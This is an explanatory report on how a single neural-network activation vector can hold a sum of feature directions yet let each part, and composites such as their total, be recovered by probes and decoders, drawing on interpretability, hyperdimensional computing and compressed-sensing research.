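# How one activation vector can hold a sum and still let each part be decoded

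## The question and the basic terms

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. This list is called an *activation vector*, and a vector of d numbers has d dimensions. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own activation vector at every layer. The activation vectors of the three models in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) have 768 dimensions (GPT-2), 2,304 (a Gemma model) and 4,096 (a Llama model).

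Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks, often treat an activation vector as a sum. Each thing that the vector represents contributes a smaller vector of its own, a *constituent*, and the activation vector is what comes out when these are added together. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, makes this picture natural, because each of its components adds its output to a running vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this out: the vector at any layer equals the token's initial embedding plus everything that the components have added since. (That sum runs over pieces of machinery and not over meanings, so it makes the picture plausible without proving it.)

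Adding ordinary numbers loses information. Someone who has only the sum 8 can't tell whether it came from 3 + 5 or 2 + 6. A sum of vectors can sometimes be separated back into its parts, and the question is when this is possible.

### Reading a part with a dot product

Take two directions in the plane, a₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and a₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), each of length 1. Stretch a₁ by the first number, stretch a₂ by the second, and add:

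3a₁ + 5a₂ = (−2.2, 5.4)

2a₁ + 6a₂ = (−3.6, 5.2)

The two vector sums differ, even though 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both equal 8. We can recover 3 and 5 from (−2.2, 5.4), although neither is one of its entries, by taking *dot products*. A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. The dot product of (−2.2, 5.4) with a₁ is −1.32 + 4.32 = 3, and with a₂ it is 1.76 + 3.24 = 5. The dot products of (−3.6, 5.2) with a₁ and a₂ are 2 and 6.

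This works because a₁ and a₂ are *orthogonal*, meaning they are at right angles and their dot product is zero. The part of the vector along a₂ therefore doesn't change a reading along a₁. The plane has two dimensions, enough for two unknown numbers, while the number line has only one dimension.

### The linear model

For the mathematics in this report, a *feature* only needs to be a property of the input that has a value. "Mentions a cat" might have the value 1 for some texts and 0 for the rest, while "sounds happy" might come in degrees. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define a feature as a function from texts to numbers, so a feature exists whether or not any network represents it. Barez and colleagues instead reserve the word for a structure inside the activation space, and they expect changing that structure to change the model's behaviour.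 Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three definitions without firmly committing to any of them.

Suppose there are m possible features, with values z₁ to zₘ. The linear model of an activation vector x is

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where aᵢ, the *representation vector* of feature i, is the direction that the feature adds to x when it is active, that is, when its value is not zero. The number of features active in one input is k. When k is much smaller than m the features are *sparse*, which seems a fair guess about language: any one sentence touches on very few of the things that sentences can be about.

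The model allows features to be complicated functions of the text. A network may need many layers to work out that a passage is sarcastic, for example. Elhage and colleagues point out that only the step from the feature values to the activation vector has to be linear. The model is still an approximation. Barez and colleagues separate a strong version, in which every concept has a direction, from a weak one, in which some concepts do. They find good support for the weak version but list counterexamples to the strong one, such as features spread over several interacting subspaces.

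To read feature i back out, take the dot product of x with a *probe vector* bᵢ. By the equation above, the result is

bᵢ·x = z₁(bᵢ·a₁) + z₂(bᵢ·a₂) + … + zₘ(bᵢ·aₘ)

An ideal probe vector bᵢ has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's representation vector aᵢ and 0 with every other representation vector. *Interference* is anything the other active features add to the reading.

A feature's probe vector and representation vector can point in different directions. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature whose directions overlap. For example, suppose the representation vectors are (1, 0) for cat and (0.6, 0.8) for happy, and a text has cat = 3 and happy = 5. The activation vector is then x = (6, 4). The dot product of x with the cat representation vector is 6 instead of 3, because the happy feature adds 3. The probe vector (1, −0.75) is orthogonal to the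 happy representation vector, so its dot product with x gives the correct cat value, 6 − 3 = 3. Similarly, the probe vector (0, 1.25) is orthogonal to the cat representation vector and gives 5 for happy. Orthogonal representation vectors are convenient but unnecessary for exact recovery, which requires each probe vector to be orthogonal to the *other* features' representation vectors.

### Enough dimensions, and too few

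Such probe vectors always exist when the representation vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Each representation vector then has a nonzero component at right angles to all the others. A probe vector along that component, scaled so that its dot product with the representation vector is 1, gives the value of that vector's feature and is unaffected by the other features. A d-dimensional space contains at most d linearly independent vectors, so this requires m ≤ d, but any number of features can be active at once.

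"Exact" here assumes that x has no noise. If happy had been (0.99, 0.14), nearly parallel to cat, the probe vector for cat would have been about (1, −7.07), and an error of 0.1 in the second entry of x would have changed the reading by about 0.7. Recovery is possible whenever the vectors are independent, but it is less sensitive to noise when the angles between them are wide.

Once m is greater than d, independence is out of reach. The linear model now amounts to d equations in m unknowns, and such a system is *underdetermined*: if one set of values fits, infinitely many do. The smallest instructive case has three features in the plane, and it appears in a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Point three vectors of length 1 outward at angles of 120 degrees:

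a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The three feature vectors add up to zero. A text in which all three features have the value 1 therefore produces the vector (0, 0), as does a text in which none is active, so no decoder can tell the two apart. The same problem affects other vectors. The values (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) both produce (2, 0), because adding the same amount to all three values doesn't change the vector.

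Recovering the values then requires knowing something more about them, usually that they are sparse. If we know that only one feature is active, (2, 0) can only mean (2, 0, 0). The general rule comes from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, which *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* applies to gene regulation. If any 2k of the representation vectors are linearly independent, then no two different sets of values with at most k active features each produce the same x. Suppose two such sets did produce the same x. Their difference would have at most 2k nonzero values, and the representation vectors weighted by those values would add up to zero, which independence forbids.

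Any two of the three vectors in the plane are independent, so the rule guarantees recovery for k = 1. It gives no guarantee for k = 2, which would require four independent vectors, and recovery can fail there because (0, 1, 1) and (−1, 0, 0) both produce (−1, 0). If values are never negative, (−1, 0, 0) is ruled out, and no two inputs with at most two active features produce the same vector.

Even when x has only one explanation, there may be no convenient way to find it. A simple decoder takes the dot product of x with each of the three representation vectors and replaces negative results with zero. Shi and colleagues show that this decoder is exact when a single feature is active and its value is positive. For (0, 1, 1), it returns (0, 0.5, 0.5), so the right features are active but their values are halved. Results on capacity give more precise answers than these small cases can about how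 many features fit before different kinds of decoders fail.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

*Superposition* means storing more features (m) than there are dimensions (d). Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, add the condition that some decoder must recover the features' values to a stated accuracy. The hard part is recovering these values, since many directions easily fit into a small space.

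Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to rewrite activation vectors as sparse sums of learned directions. The ones for Gemma in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* take vectors with 2,304 dimensions and have about 16,000 directions, and roughly 100 of the directions are active at a time. Their designers chose the number 16,000, so it doesn't measure how many features the model has.

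Superposition is distinct from the existence of *polysemantic neurons*, though people often confuse the two. A neuron here is a single entry of the activation vector, and it is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, such as Python code and romance novels. Superposition makes such neurons unavoidable, since there are more features than entries to hold them, but polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues give a simple example with two features stored along the two axes of the plane. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions remain orthogonal, so two dot products still recover both features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes the same distinction, and Barez and colleagues conclude that polysemantic neurons alone do not establish superposition in large language models, where it remains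 a hypothesis.

### Four meanings of "the part is in there"

So far the representation vectors were given and the only issue was recovering values. With a trained network, someone who reports that a piece of information "is in" an activation vector may mean any of four things:

- it is *present*: some decoder, however elaborate, could recover it;
- it is *readable*: a linear probe, a decoder that learns one fixed weighted sum of the vector's entries, can recover it;
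- the network *computed* it, as opposed to passing along traces of its input from which an outsider could work it out;
- the network *uses* it: later steps depend on it.

To say that information is present in activation vectors is a very weak claim. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models turn different texts into different sequences of activation vectors, and they built an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) concludes that recovery therefore has a single correct answer, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. The proof also implies that the vectors contain anything one could work out from the text, including things the network never uses. *Use and usability* (2026) gives a biological example. With a complicated enough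 decoder, one could say that the retina represents the identity of objects.

Readability, or *linear accessibility*, is the further requirement that a linear probe can recover the feature from the vector. It matters because a typical layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a single neuron in the next layer can pick up in one step whatever a linear probe can read. Garg and colleagues stress that a feature can enter the vector linearly without being linearly readable from it. Shi and colleagues work through a one-dimensional example in which two independent yes-or-no features share a single number, x = z₁ − z₂. A decoder can treat x = 1 as the first feature being on, x = −1 as the second, and x = 0 as neither, and it will be wrong only when both are on together. When each feature is on one time in a hundred, this decoder accounts for 99 per cent of the variance of each. The best linear probe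 accounts for half, however rare the features are.

Real models can also hold information that an ordinary probe fails to read, so a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, looked for a digit from an arithmetic question in the activation vector at the last token of the prompt. The test for presence used ten versions of each question that differed only in that digit. Subtracting the average of the ten vectors removed what they shared, and a probe on the remainder identified the digit 79 to 88 per cent of the time on average in three of the four models, and more often in the fourth. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, identified it 12 to 27 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. More training data raised this to 52 per cent at best.

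A successful probe has the opposite weakness, because it may itself compute the value it reads out. The earlier vector (−2.2, 5.4) holds 3 and 5 along separate directions. Its dot product with a₁ + a₂ is 8, so a linear probe can read the total although nothing has computed it as a separate value. Shi and colleagues cite a related mathematical result. If a suitable one-layer network with random, untrained weights is wide enough, a linear readout can recover whether both members of any pair of yes-or-no features are on.

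A vector may contain a value that the network computed but does not use from that vector. Shalev Merin gave a language model prompts that ask for the capital of the country containing some city. The model never writes the country's name, but a probe at the last token could read the country 92 to 100 per cent of the time from layer 12 onward. Replacing the whole activation vector at that token with one from another prompt left the answer unchanged, but doing the same at an earlier token, where the model does use the country, changed it.

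Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found something similar in two-layer networks that learned to close nested brackets. A linear probe could estimate how deeply nested the current position was (a correlation of 0.67 with the truth on the harder tasks), but deleting the directions it relied on did not reduce accuracy on those tasks. Blocking the network's attention to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy by about 97 percentage points. However, further interventions suggested that the same directions do help to steer that attention, so information that seems unused may be unused only by the route the experimenter cut. Still, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends the same general method of showing use, by removing or changing the information and checking whether later computation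 changes as expected.

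## How adding vectors keeps the parts readable

Once features outnumber dimensions, no choice of probe vectors removes all interference, but the simplest way to keep it small is to pick the directions at random. The field called *vector symbolic architectures* or *hyperdimensional computing* does this deliberately. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) traces the field's ideas to the late 1980s and early 1990s. Its founders wanted neural networks that could store symbols, such as words or names of objects, and combine them into larger structures.

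The basic procedure needs no training:

1. Draw a random vector, called a *code*, for each of the m symbols in a vocabulary. The codes are the representation vectors, and all m of them together are the dictionary.
2. Choose k symbols and add their codes. The result is the activation vector x.
3. Take the dot product of x with every code in the dictionary, which gives m readings.
4. Keep the k largest readings, or all the readings above some threshold.

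Each symbol's code is also its probe vector, so it doesn't need a corrected probe like the ones for "cat" and "happy". Without that correction, every reading contains some interference, and the vectors are long to keep it small. Kanerva (2026) uses 10,000 dimensions as the standard example in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*.

### Why random codes barely overlap

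Suppose we set each of the d entries of a code to +1/√d or −1/√d by flipping a fair coin. The squares of the entries add up to 1, so every code has length 1. The dot product of two different codes is a sum of d independent terms, each equally likely to be +1/d or −1/d, so most of them cancel. Each term has mean 0 and variance 1/d². The variances of independent terms add, so the dot product has variance d × 1/d² = 1/d and a typical size of 1/√d, which is about 0.03 for d = 1,000.

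A vocabulary of 10,000 symbols has about 50 million pairs of codes. By the same calculation, the largest overlap between any two codes should be only about 0.18, an angle of roughly 80 degrees. A space of 1,000 dimensions can have at most 1,000 directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension d, as Kleyko and colleagues explain in their survey.

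### The noise in a reading

If x is the sum of k codes, the reading for symbol j is the dot product of its code aⱼ with x. This equals the sum of k dot products, one between aⱼ and each code in x.

If symbol j is a member of the sum, one of those products is aⱼ·aⱼ = 1 and the other k − 1 are random overlaps. If it isn't a member, all k are random overlaps. Members therefore read about 1 and non-members about 0. The variance of each overlap is 1/d, so the readings have variance (k − 1)/d for members and k/d for non-members. In both cases the spread (the standard deviation) is close to

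√(k/d)

The square root matters a lot here. With 20 codes in the sum and a typical overlap of 0.03, the interference would be about 0.63 if all the overlaps had the same sign. Random signs bring it down to 0.14. (Worst-case guarantees have to allow for the unlucky alignments, which is why they permit much smaller sums.)

Take d = 1,000, k = 20 and m = 10,000, and count a symbol as present if its reading is above 0.5. The interference is the sum of many small independent terms, so it closely follows a normal distribution. The threshold is 0.5/0.141 ≈ 3.5 standard deviations above the average reading for a non-member. A normal variable goes that high about twice in 10,000 draws, so among the 9,980 non-members we expect about two false members. A member is missed if its reading falls by the same distance, but with only 20 members, this happens in about one sum out of 350.

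The next table changes one quantity at a time and keeps the threshold at 0.5.

| Dimensions d | Active k | Vocabulary m | Spread | Expected false members | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.003 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.003 | almost 0 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 10,000 | 0.20 | 62 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 100,000 | 0.14 | 20 | 0.003 |

A tenfold larger vocabulary produces ten times as many false members, because ten times as many symbols can match by chance. Doubling k adds even more false members, because it widens the noise for every symbol, and the tail of a normal distribution is very sensitive to its width. Doubling d has the opposite effect because it narrows the noise.

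When non-members outnumber members 500 to 1, a threshold above 0.5 works better than one halfway between 0 and 1. Raising it to 0.6 in the original case reduces the expected false members from 2 to about 0.11 and increases the expected misses only to about 0.04. Someone who knows that k = 20 can skip the threshold and keep the 20 largest readings. This usually recovers the set exactly, because the highest non-member typically reads about 0.54 and the lowest member about 0.74.

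The calculation also explains why, as Kanerva emphasises, every part of the vector carries the same information as the whole, only less precisely. Discarding half of the 1,000 entries and rescaling the rest leaves a sum of the same 20 symbols in 500 dimensions, and the spread of its readings rises from 0.14 to 0.2.

How good is the normal approximation? Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derived an exact law for codes whose entries are themselves normally distributed. Once the length of x is fixed, the non-member readings are independent normal variables with average 0, and their spread is that length divided by √d. The errors are linked only through the length, so a sum that happens to be long is noisier for every non-member together. At d = 1,000 the length varies by about 2 per cent, which hardly matters. (Codes of this kind also vary in length themselves, and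 this changes the variance for members from (k − 1)/d to (k + 1)/d.)

### Where members and non-members blur together

Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020), in *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, tested directly whether the vectors in a sum can be distinguished from vectors left out of it. They had been encoding the positions of several vehicles in one vector for automated driving and needed to know how much it could hold. For each sum length, they drew twice that many random vectors, added the first half, and compared the sum with every vector drawn. They did this in 256, 512 and 1,024 dimensions, with three random sets of vectors for each length.

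They used the *cosine*, the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. A sum of k codes has a length of about √k, so a member's cosine is about 1/√k and shrinks as k grows, while the spread for non-members stays at 1/√d. Dividing by the lengths rescales members and non-members equally, so the ratio of the gap between them to the spread is √(d/k) for both the cosine and the dot product.

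Mirus and colleagues used two cut-offs, at two and three times the spread of a random cosine. Vectors of the three sizes could hold roughly 50, 100 and 200 items with the lower cut-off, and 25, 50 and 100 with the higher one. The noise calculation gives similar figures. The average member's cosine falls to the lower cut-off when 1/√k = 2/√d, or k = d/4, which is 64 items in 256 dimensions. It falls to the higher cut-off when k = d/9, or about 28 items.

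In 256 dimensions, the readings for members and non-members overlapped so much beyond about 80 summed vectors that the two groups became nearly indistinguishable. At 80, the gap between the average readings is √(256/80) ≈ 1.8 standard deviations, so a threshold halfway between them should still classify about 81 per cent of the vectors correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the experiment used equal numbers of members and non-members. In a vocabulary of 10,000, the same error rate would produce over 1,800 false members alongside 80 real ones, making the readout useless for listing what the sum contains.

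### Parts of unequal strength

So far every active symbol has had the value 1, but the features in a trained network vary in strength. By the same derivation, if feature i has value zᵢ, its reading is zᵢ plus interference whose variance is the sum of the squares of all the other values, divided by d.

Strong features therefore make weak ones harder to read. If one of the 20 symbols in the earlier 1,000-dimensional example has the value 10, the spread of the non-member readings rises from 0.14 to √(119/1,000) ≈ 0.34, and a threshold of 0.5 now lets through more than 700 false members. The strong symbol itself is easy to read, since its reading is centered on 10 with a spread of 0.14. A decoder can estimate the strong symbol first, subtract its contribution from x and then read the others, which brings the noise back to about 0.14. Some of the better decoders described below use the same method.

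### Identifying an item, and detecting whether there is one

Thresholding tests whether a particular symbol is present. Sometimes we already know that some symbol is there and only want to know which. In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) call this task classification and calculate how often it succeeds.

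They considered a sequence of k tokens, each drawn at random from an alphabet of m. The network marks each token's position by transforming its code before adding it (a form of binding), and reverses the transformation to read that position. Every position holds exactly one token, so the decoder just picks the code with the largest reading. When k is large, the probability that it picks correctly is

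p = ∫ φ(h) · Φ(h + s)^(m−1) dh, with s = √(d/k)

where the integral runs over all values of h. The parts are as follows:

- s is the signal-to-noise ratio. The correct token leads by 1 on average and the noise has a spread of √(k/d), so the lead measured in spreads is √(d/k).
- h is the luck of the correct token, meaning how many spreads its reading lies above its average. φ(h) is the normal density, which weights each amount of luck by how often it occurs.
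- Φ(h + s) is the probability that one particular wrong token reads lower than the correct one, given that luck.
- The power m − 1 is there because the correct token has to beat all of the wrong ones.

If s = 0, there is no signal and the formula gives 1/m, the success rate of a blind guess.

In our case s = √50 ≈ 7.1. The difference between two noisy readings has a spread of 0.141 × √2 = 0.2, so the correct token reads 5 spreads higher than each wrong token on average. A given wrong token reads higher than the correct one about three times in ten million. With 9,999 wrong tokens, the decoder gets each position right about 99.7 per cent of the time, and all 20 positions about 94 per cent of the time. The vector is no less noisy than the one that gave two false members at a threshold of 0.5, but the decoder can now compare a false candidate with the correct one, which usually reads close to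 1, instead of with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

In *detection*, a position may be empty. The decoder therefore needs a threshold for reporting that no token is present, and it can also fail by rejecting a token that was present. The formula has the same integrand as for classification, but the integral starts at the threshold (on the scale of h) instead of at minus infinity. Because the integral covers a smaller range, detection is never more accurate than classification. Raising the threshold gives more misses and fewer false alarms.

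When errors are rare, Frady and colleagues have a simpler approximation for an error rate of ε:

d/k = 4[ln(m − 1) − ln(2ε)]

This rule gives about 52 dimensions per stored item for an error rate of 1 per cent with 10,000 symbols, which slightly overestimates the number needed. Making the vocabulary ten times larger adds about 9 dimensions per item.

The formula doesn't depend on how the codes were drawn. Frady and colleagues checked it against simulations of codes with entries of ±1, normally distributed entries, and complex entries of random phase, and one curve fitted them all. Setting many entries to zero made no difference either, as long as each code kept some nonzero entries, because it weakens signal and noise equally. The formula can also easily include noise from outside. With entries of ±1, random noise of variance 1 per entry added at readout harms decoding about as much as one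 more item in the sum.

### Half a bit per dimension

Picking one token out of 10,000 takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. Reading twenty positions almost without error therefore yields about 264 bits from the sum's 1,000 dimensions, or 0.26 bits per dimension.

Adding more items makes each one less reliable, but the total information recovered still rises for a while. With 40 items, the formula gives an accuracy of roughly 86 per cent, and the sum yields about 0.44 bits per dimension after allowing for errors. Frady and colleagues found a maximum of nearly 0.4 bits for an alphabet of 27 and a little over 0.5 for large alphabets, which is usually summarized as half a bit per dimension. Tony Plate, one of the field's founders, had earlier estimated between 0.11 and 0.15 bits, because he used an approximation that is good only when errors are rare, which is far from the case at the real maximum.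 Recovering every item correctly limits the sum to less than half a bit per dimension.

Frady and colleagues tested whether a network could do better by learning its codes. They trained the encoding and decoding weights of a 1,000-dimensional network by gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce errors, and left the recurrent weights random. Performance rose to the level that theory predicts for random codes, then stopped improving. Very long training even made it worse when the network was heavily loaded. However, the tokens were random, so the network had no patterns to exploit, and the result is weak evidence about codes for data that do have patterns.

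A better decoder helps. Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, compared ten ways of decoding the same kind of sum, mostly in 500 dimensions. Plain dot products performed as the 2017 theory predicts. One improvement that takes little computation keeps a fixed linear readout but adjusts each probe vector for the expected overlaps among the codes, much as the corrected "cat" probe did for two features. It helped substantially with small alphabets.

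The larger gains came from decoders that read all the positions together. In *explaining away*, the decoder first guesses every item. Then, for each position, it subtracts the codes it guessed for all the others and reads again. Suppose 19 of our 20 guesses are right. Subtracting those 19 codes leaves exactly the code of the last item, which reads 1 against a background with a spread of only 0.03. If many of the guesses are wrong, subtracting them adds noise instead, so one variant subtracts the most confident guess first and then revises the rest.

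By combining such subtraction with methods from compressed sensing, Kleyko and colleagues reached 1.40 bits per dimension for the smaller alphabets (up from 1.20) and 1.26 for the larger ones (up from 0.60). Half a bit per dimension is therefore a limit on separate dot-product readings, and the vector itself holds a good deal more. Recovering the additional information takes more computation, because the best methods repeat their estimates many times, while a dot-product readout is a single matrix multiplication.

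### Recovering words from summed embeddings

Random codes make the mathematics easy, but trained networks don't use them. *Word embeddings* are an intermediate case. A training procedure assigns these vectors to words so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. People often represent a sentence by adding up the embeddings of its words, which is the linear model with zᵢ equal to the number of times word i occurs. Recovering the values of zᵢ then means recovering the *bag of words*, the list of words with their counts but without their order.

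White, Togneri and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Bags of Words from the Sums of their Word Embeddings*, recovered the words from a sum of embeddings with a greedy algorithm, which builds up the bag of words in steps and takes the option that looks best at each step. They believed it was the first method of its kind, and showed qualitatively that it could recreate the words of sentences from a large corpus.

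They also proved that finding the best-fitting bag is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm handles every case unless P = NP. The proof starts from the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the integers in a list add up to zero. One can turn the integers into a vocabulary of vectors and choose a target so that the best selection of vectors shows whether such a subset exists. This vocabulary can be contrived, so the proof doesn't establish how hard the problem is for real sentences and real embeddings.

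Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018), in *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, measured how well the words in real documents can be recovered from the sum of their embeddings. They tested film reviews from two collections, using embeddings with between 50 and 1,600 dimensions. They trained the embeddings on Amazon reviews and compared them with random ±1 codes.

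The decoder was *basis pursuit*, a standard method from compressed sensing. It chooses the word weights that produce the sum with the smallest total of absolute values, and these tend to include few nonzero weights. Arora and colleagues measured what share of the recovered words were in the sum and what share of the words in the sum were recovered. The trained embeddings needed half as many dimensions as the random codes for near-perfect recovery.

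At first this seems odd, because good codes are supposed to be nearly orthogonal and the embeddings of related words overlap heavily by design. If "film" and "movie" have a dot product of 0.7, a text that contains only "film" gives "movie" a reading of at least 0.7 before any other interference, well above our threshold.

The advantage of trained embeddings over random codes depended on the texts. When Arora and colleagues replaced the reviews with randomly chosen words, the trained embeddings did worse than random codes (in 200 dimensions). Similarly, learning didn't help with random tokens in the experiment by Frady and colleagues. Training seems to improve the codes for word combinations that people actually write, while making them worse for combinations that hardly ever occur.

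Khodak (2018), in *On the Compressed Sensing Properties of Word Embeddings*, gives a geometric explanation that he developed with the same colleagues. Word counts are never negative, so only non-negative weights matter. Suppose a flat surface passes through the embeddings of all the words in a document, with every other word's embedding and the origin on the same side of it. Equivalently, some vector w has w·aᵢ = 1 for every word in the document and w·aⱼ < 1 for every other word.

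For any non-negative weights that reproduce the sum x, w·x equals the sum of each weight times its word's dot product with w. With the true counts, w·x is the total count, because each word in the document has a dot product of 1 with w. A word outside the document adds less than its weight to w·x, so any weights that include one need a larger total to reach the same value. The weights with the smallest total therefore use only words from the document, and if those words' embeddings are linearly independent, the weights equal the true counts.

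Training moves the embeddings of words that occur together closer to each other, which should make such a surface easier to find for a real document. Arora and colleagues tested this on 500 documents from each collection and found that the surface existed more often for trained embeddings than for random codes. They offer this as a partial justification and leave a rigorous explanation of why training produces the surface to later work.

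The choice of decoder matters more with trained embeddings than with random codes. Greedy methods choose words by their dot products, so overlapping embeddings can make them choose the wrong words. With the embeddings from the main experiment, a greedy method restricted to non-negative weights recovered documents almost as often as basis pursuit did. With GloVe embeddings, which were trained for a similar purpose, the same greedy method did quite poorly, although basis pursuit worked well on both sets.

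## How the same vector can also carry the total

A later layer may need a *composite*, a quantity that depends on several parts of a sum together, as well as the separate parts. The simplest composite is the total of the feature values. When every active feature has the value 1, the total is k, the number of active features.

If the representation vectors are linearly independent, adding the exact probe vectors gives a probe vector for the sum of the values. The exact probe vectors for "cat" and "happy" were (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), which add up to (1, 0.5). The text with cat = 3 and happy = 5 had the activation vector (6, 4), and its dot product with (1, 0.5) is 6 + 2 = 8.

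When there are more features than dimensions, no set of probe vectors can recover every feature exactly. A linear probe may still be able to read the total, depending on how the representation vectors are arranged.

### Adding up all the probe vectors

With random codes, each code is its own probe vector, so the obvious probe for the total is the sum of all m codes. Its dot product with x adds up all m readings. The k members contribute about 1 each, which gives the total we want, but every reading also brings its interference along. Each of the k codes in x overlaps by chance with each of the m codes in the probe, which makes about km random overlaps with a variance of 1/d each. The typical error is therefore close to

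√(km/d)

This is √m times the noise in a single reading. For d = 1,000, m = 10,000 and k = 10, it is √100 = 10, as large as the total.

Even the best probe vector reduces the error for ten random symbols only slightly, to about 9.5. To read a total, a probe vector must have the same dot product with every code, and no vector comes close to this for 10,000 random codes in 1,000 dimensions.

The probe's relative error shrinks as k grows. At k = 1,000 the total is 1,000 and the error is about 100, or 10 per cent. But by then the noise in each separate reading is about 1, as large as the signal, so the vector gives a rough total and almost no information about the individual parts.

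A non-linear decoder can recover the total at k = 10. The noise in each reading then has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 lies five standard deviations from the mean of each group. Counting the readings above the threshold gives exactly 10 about 99.7% of the time. The vector therefore contains the total, even though a linear probe fails to recover it.

### A component that all the parts share

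A network that learns its representation vectors can make the total easy to read by giving every one of them the same component. Let c be a direction of length 1, and let each representation vector be aᵢ = c + rᵢ, where rᵢ is orthogonal to c. Then

x = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)c + z₁r₁ + z₂r₂ + … + zₘrₘ

The dot product of x with c is exactly the total, however large m is. The rest of x is an ordinary sum in the other d − 1 dimensions, from which a decoder can identify the parts as before, with the usual interference.

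With the three vectors at 120 degrees in the plane, the values (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1) both produced (2, 0). If we add a third dimension and put a 1 there in every representation vector, the vectors become (1, 0, 1), (−0.5, 0.87, 1) and (−0.5, −0.87, 1). The third coordinate of the sum is then the total, the only information missing in the plane, so (2, 0, 0) now produces (2, 0, 2) and (3, 1, 1) produces (2, 0, 5).

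If a decoder uses aᵢ as the probe vector, the shared component raises every reading by the total. With ten active features, a threshold of 0.5 would then mark every feature in the dictionary as present. Using rᵢ as the probe vector avoids this.

The components along c can also differ. If feature i has component wᵢ, the dot product with c gives the weighted total w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ. For example, if the vector for each number n had component n along c, the dot product of c with a vector holding both 37 and 45 would be 82.

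Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found roughly such a line in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and tested whether one could add along it. The line fitted the model's vectors for 0 to 99 very well (R² = 0.997). Yet adding the positions of two numbers and taking the nearest answer was right on fewer than 20 per cent of the problems with answers below 100, while GPT-J itself got over 80 per cent right. This is about what one should expect, because a total along a shared direction is exact only if the representation vectors are exact. Numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of 1.6 per number, and the sum of two such numbers usually rounds to the wrong integer.

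Small counts should tolerate more error than sums of two-digit numbers. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that a linear readout could recover a running count at all four depths tested in six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. That doesn't prove that each item adds the same component. However, shifting the count directions at every item position, from the middle layers onward, moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift in three of the models and had no effect in the other three.

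### The length of the vector

If k parts have length 1 and are orthogonal, Pythagoras' theorem makes the squared length of their sum exactly k. Random codes are only nearly orthogonal, so each pair in the sum adds twice its overlap. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the typical error is

√(2k(k − 1)/d)

For ten codes in 1,000 dimensions, the typical error in the squared length is 0.42, so rounding it to the nearest whole number gives the right count about three times in four. The summed probe vectors had an error of 10 on the same vector. The squared length is more accurate because its error comes only from overlaps among the ten codes in the sum, so the other 9,990 symbols in the vocabulary don't affect it.

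When the directions are orthogonal and have length 1, though, the vector's squared length is the sum of the squared values. That equals the total if every value is 0 or 1, but not in general. The values (3, 5) and (2, 6) both total 8, but their vectors have squared lengths of 34 and 40. A linear probe also can't compute length, because it only takes weighted sums and length requires squaring.

Many language models rescale the vector to a fixed length before a layer reads it. A common method, *RMSNorm*, divides every entry by the root mean square of all the entries. Vompa (2026) points out in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that a plain sum grows longer as more features join it, whereas its length after RMSNorm is always √d, where d is the number of entries. Normalisation multiplies the signal and the interference by the same factor, so the parts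 remain as readable as before.

Even after normalisation, a decoder can infer the number of parts from the size of their readings, provided the parts are known to be equally strong. In d dimensions, each of k equal parts gives a reading of about √(d/k). With 1,000 dimensions, that is 10 for ten parts and 7.1 for twenty.

After normalisation, a strong shared component can reflect the number of parts less well than a weak one. If aᵢ = c + rᵢ and each rᵢ has length 1, the shared part of x grows like k while the rest grows only like √k, so a strong c soon accounts for nearly all of the length. If c has length 1, going from ten parts to twenty raises the normalised reading along c by only 2 per cent. If c has length 0.1, the same change raises it by 35 per cent.

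### Composites that need computation

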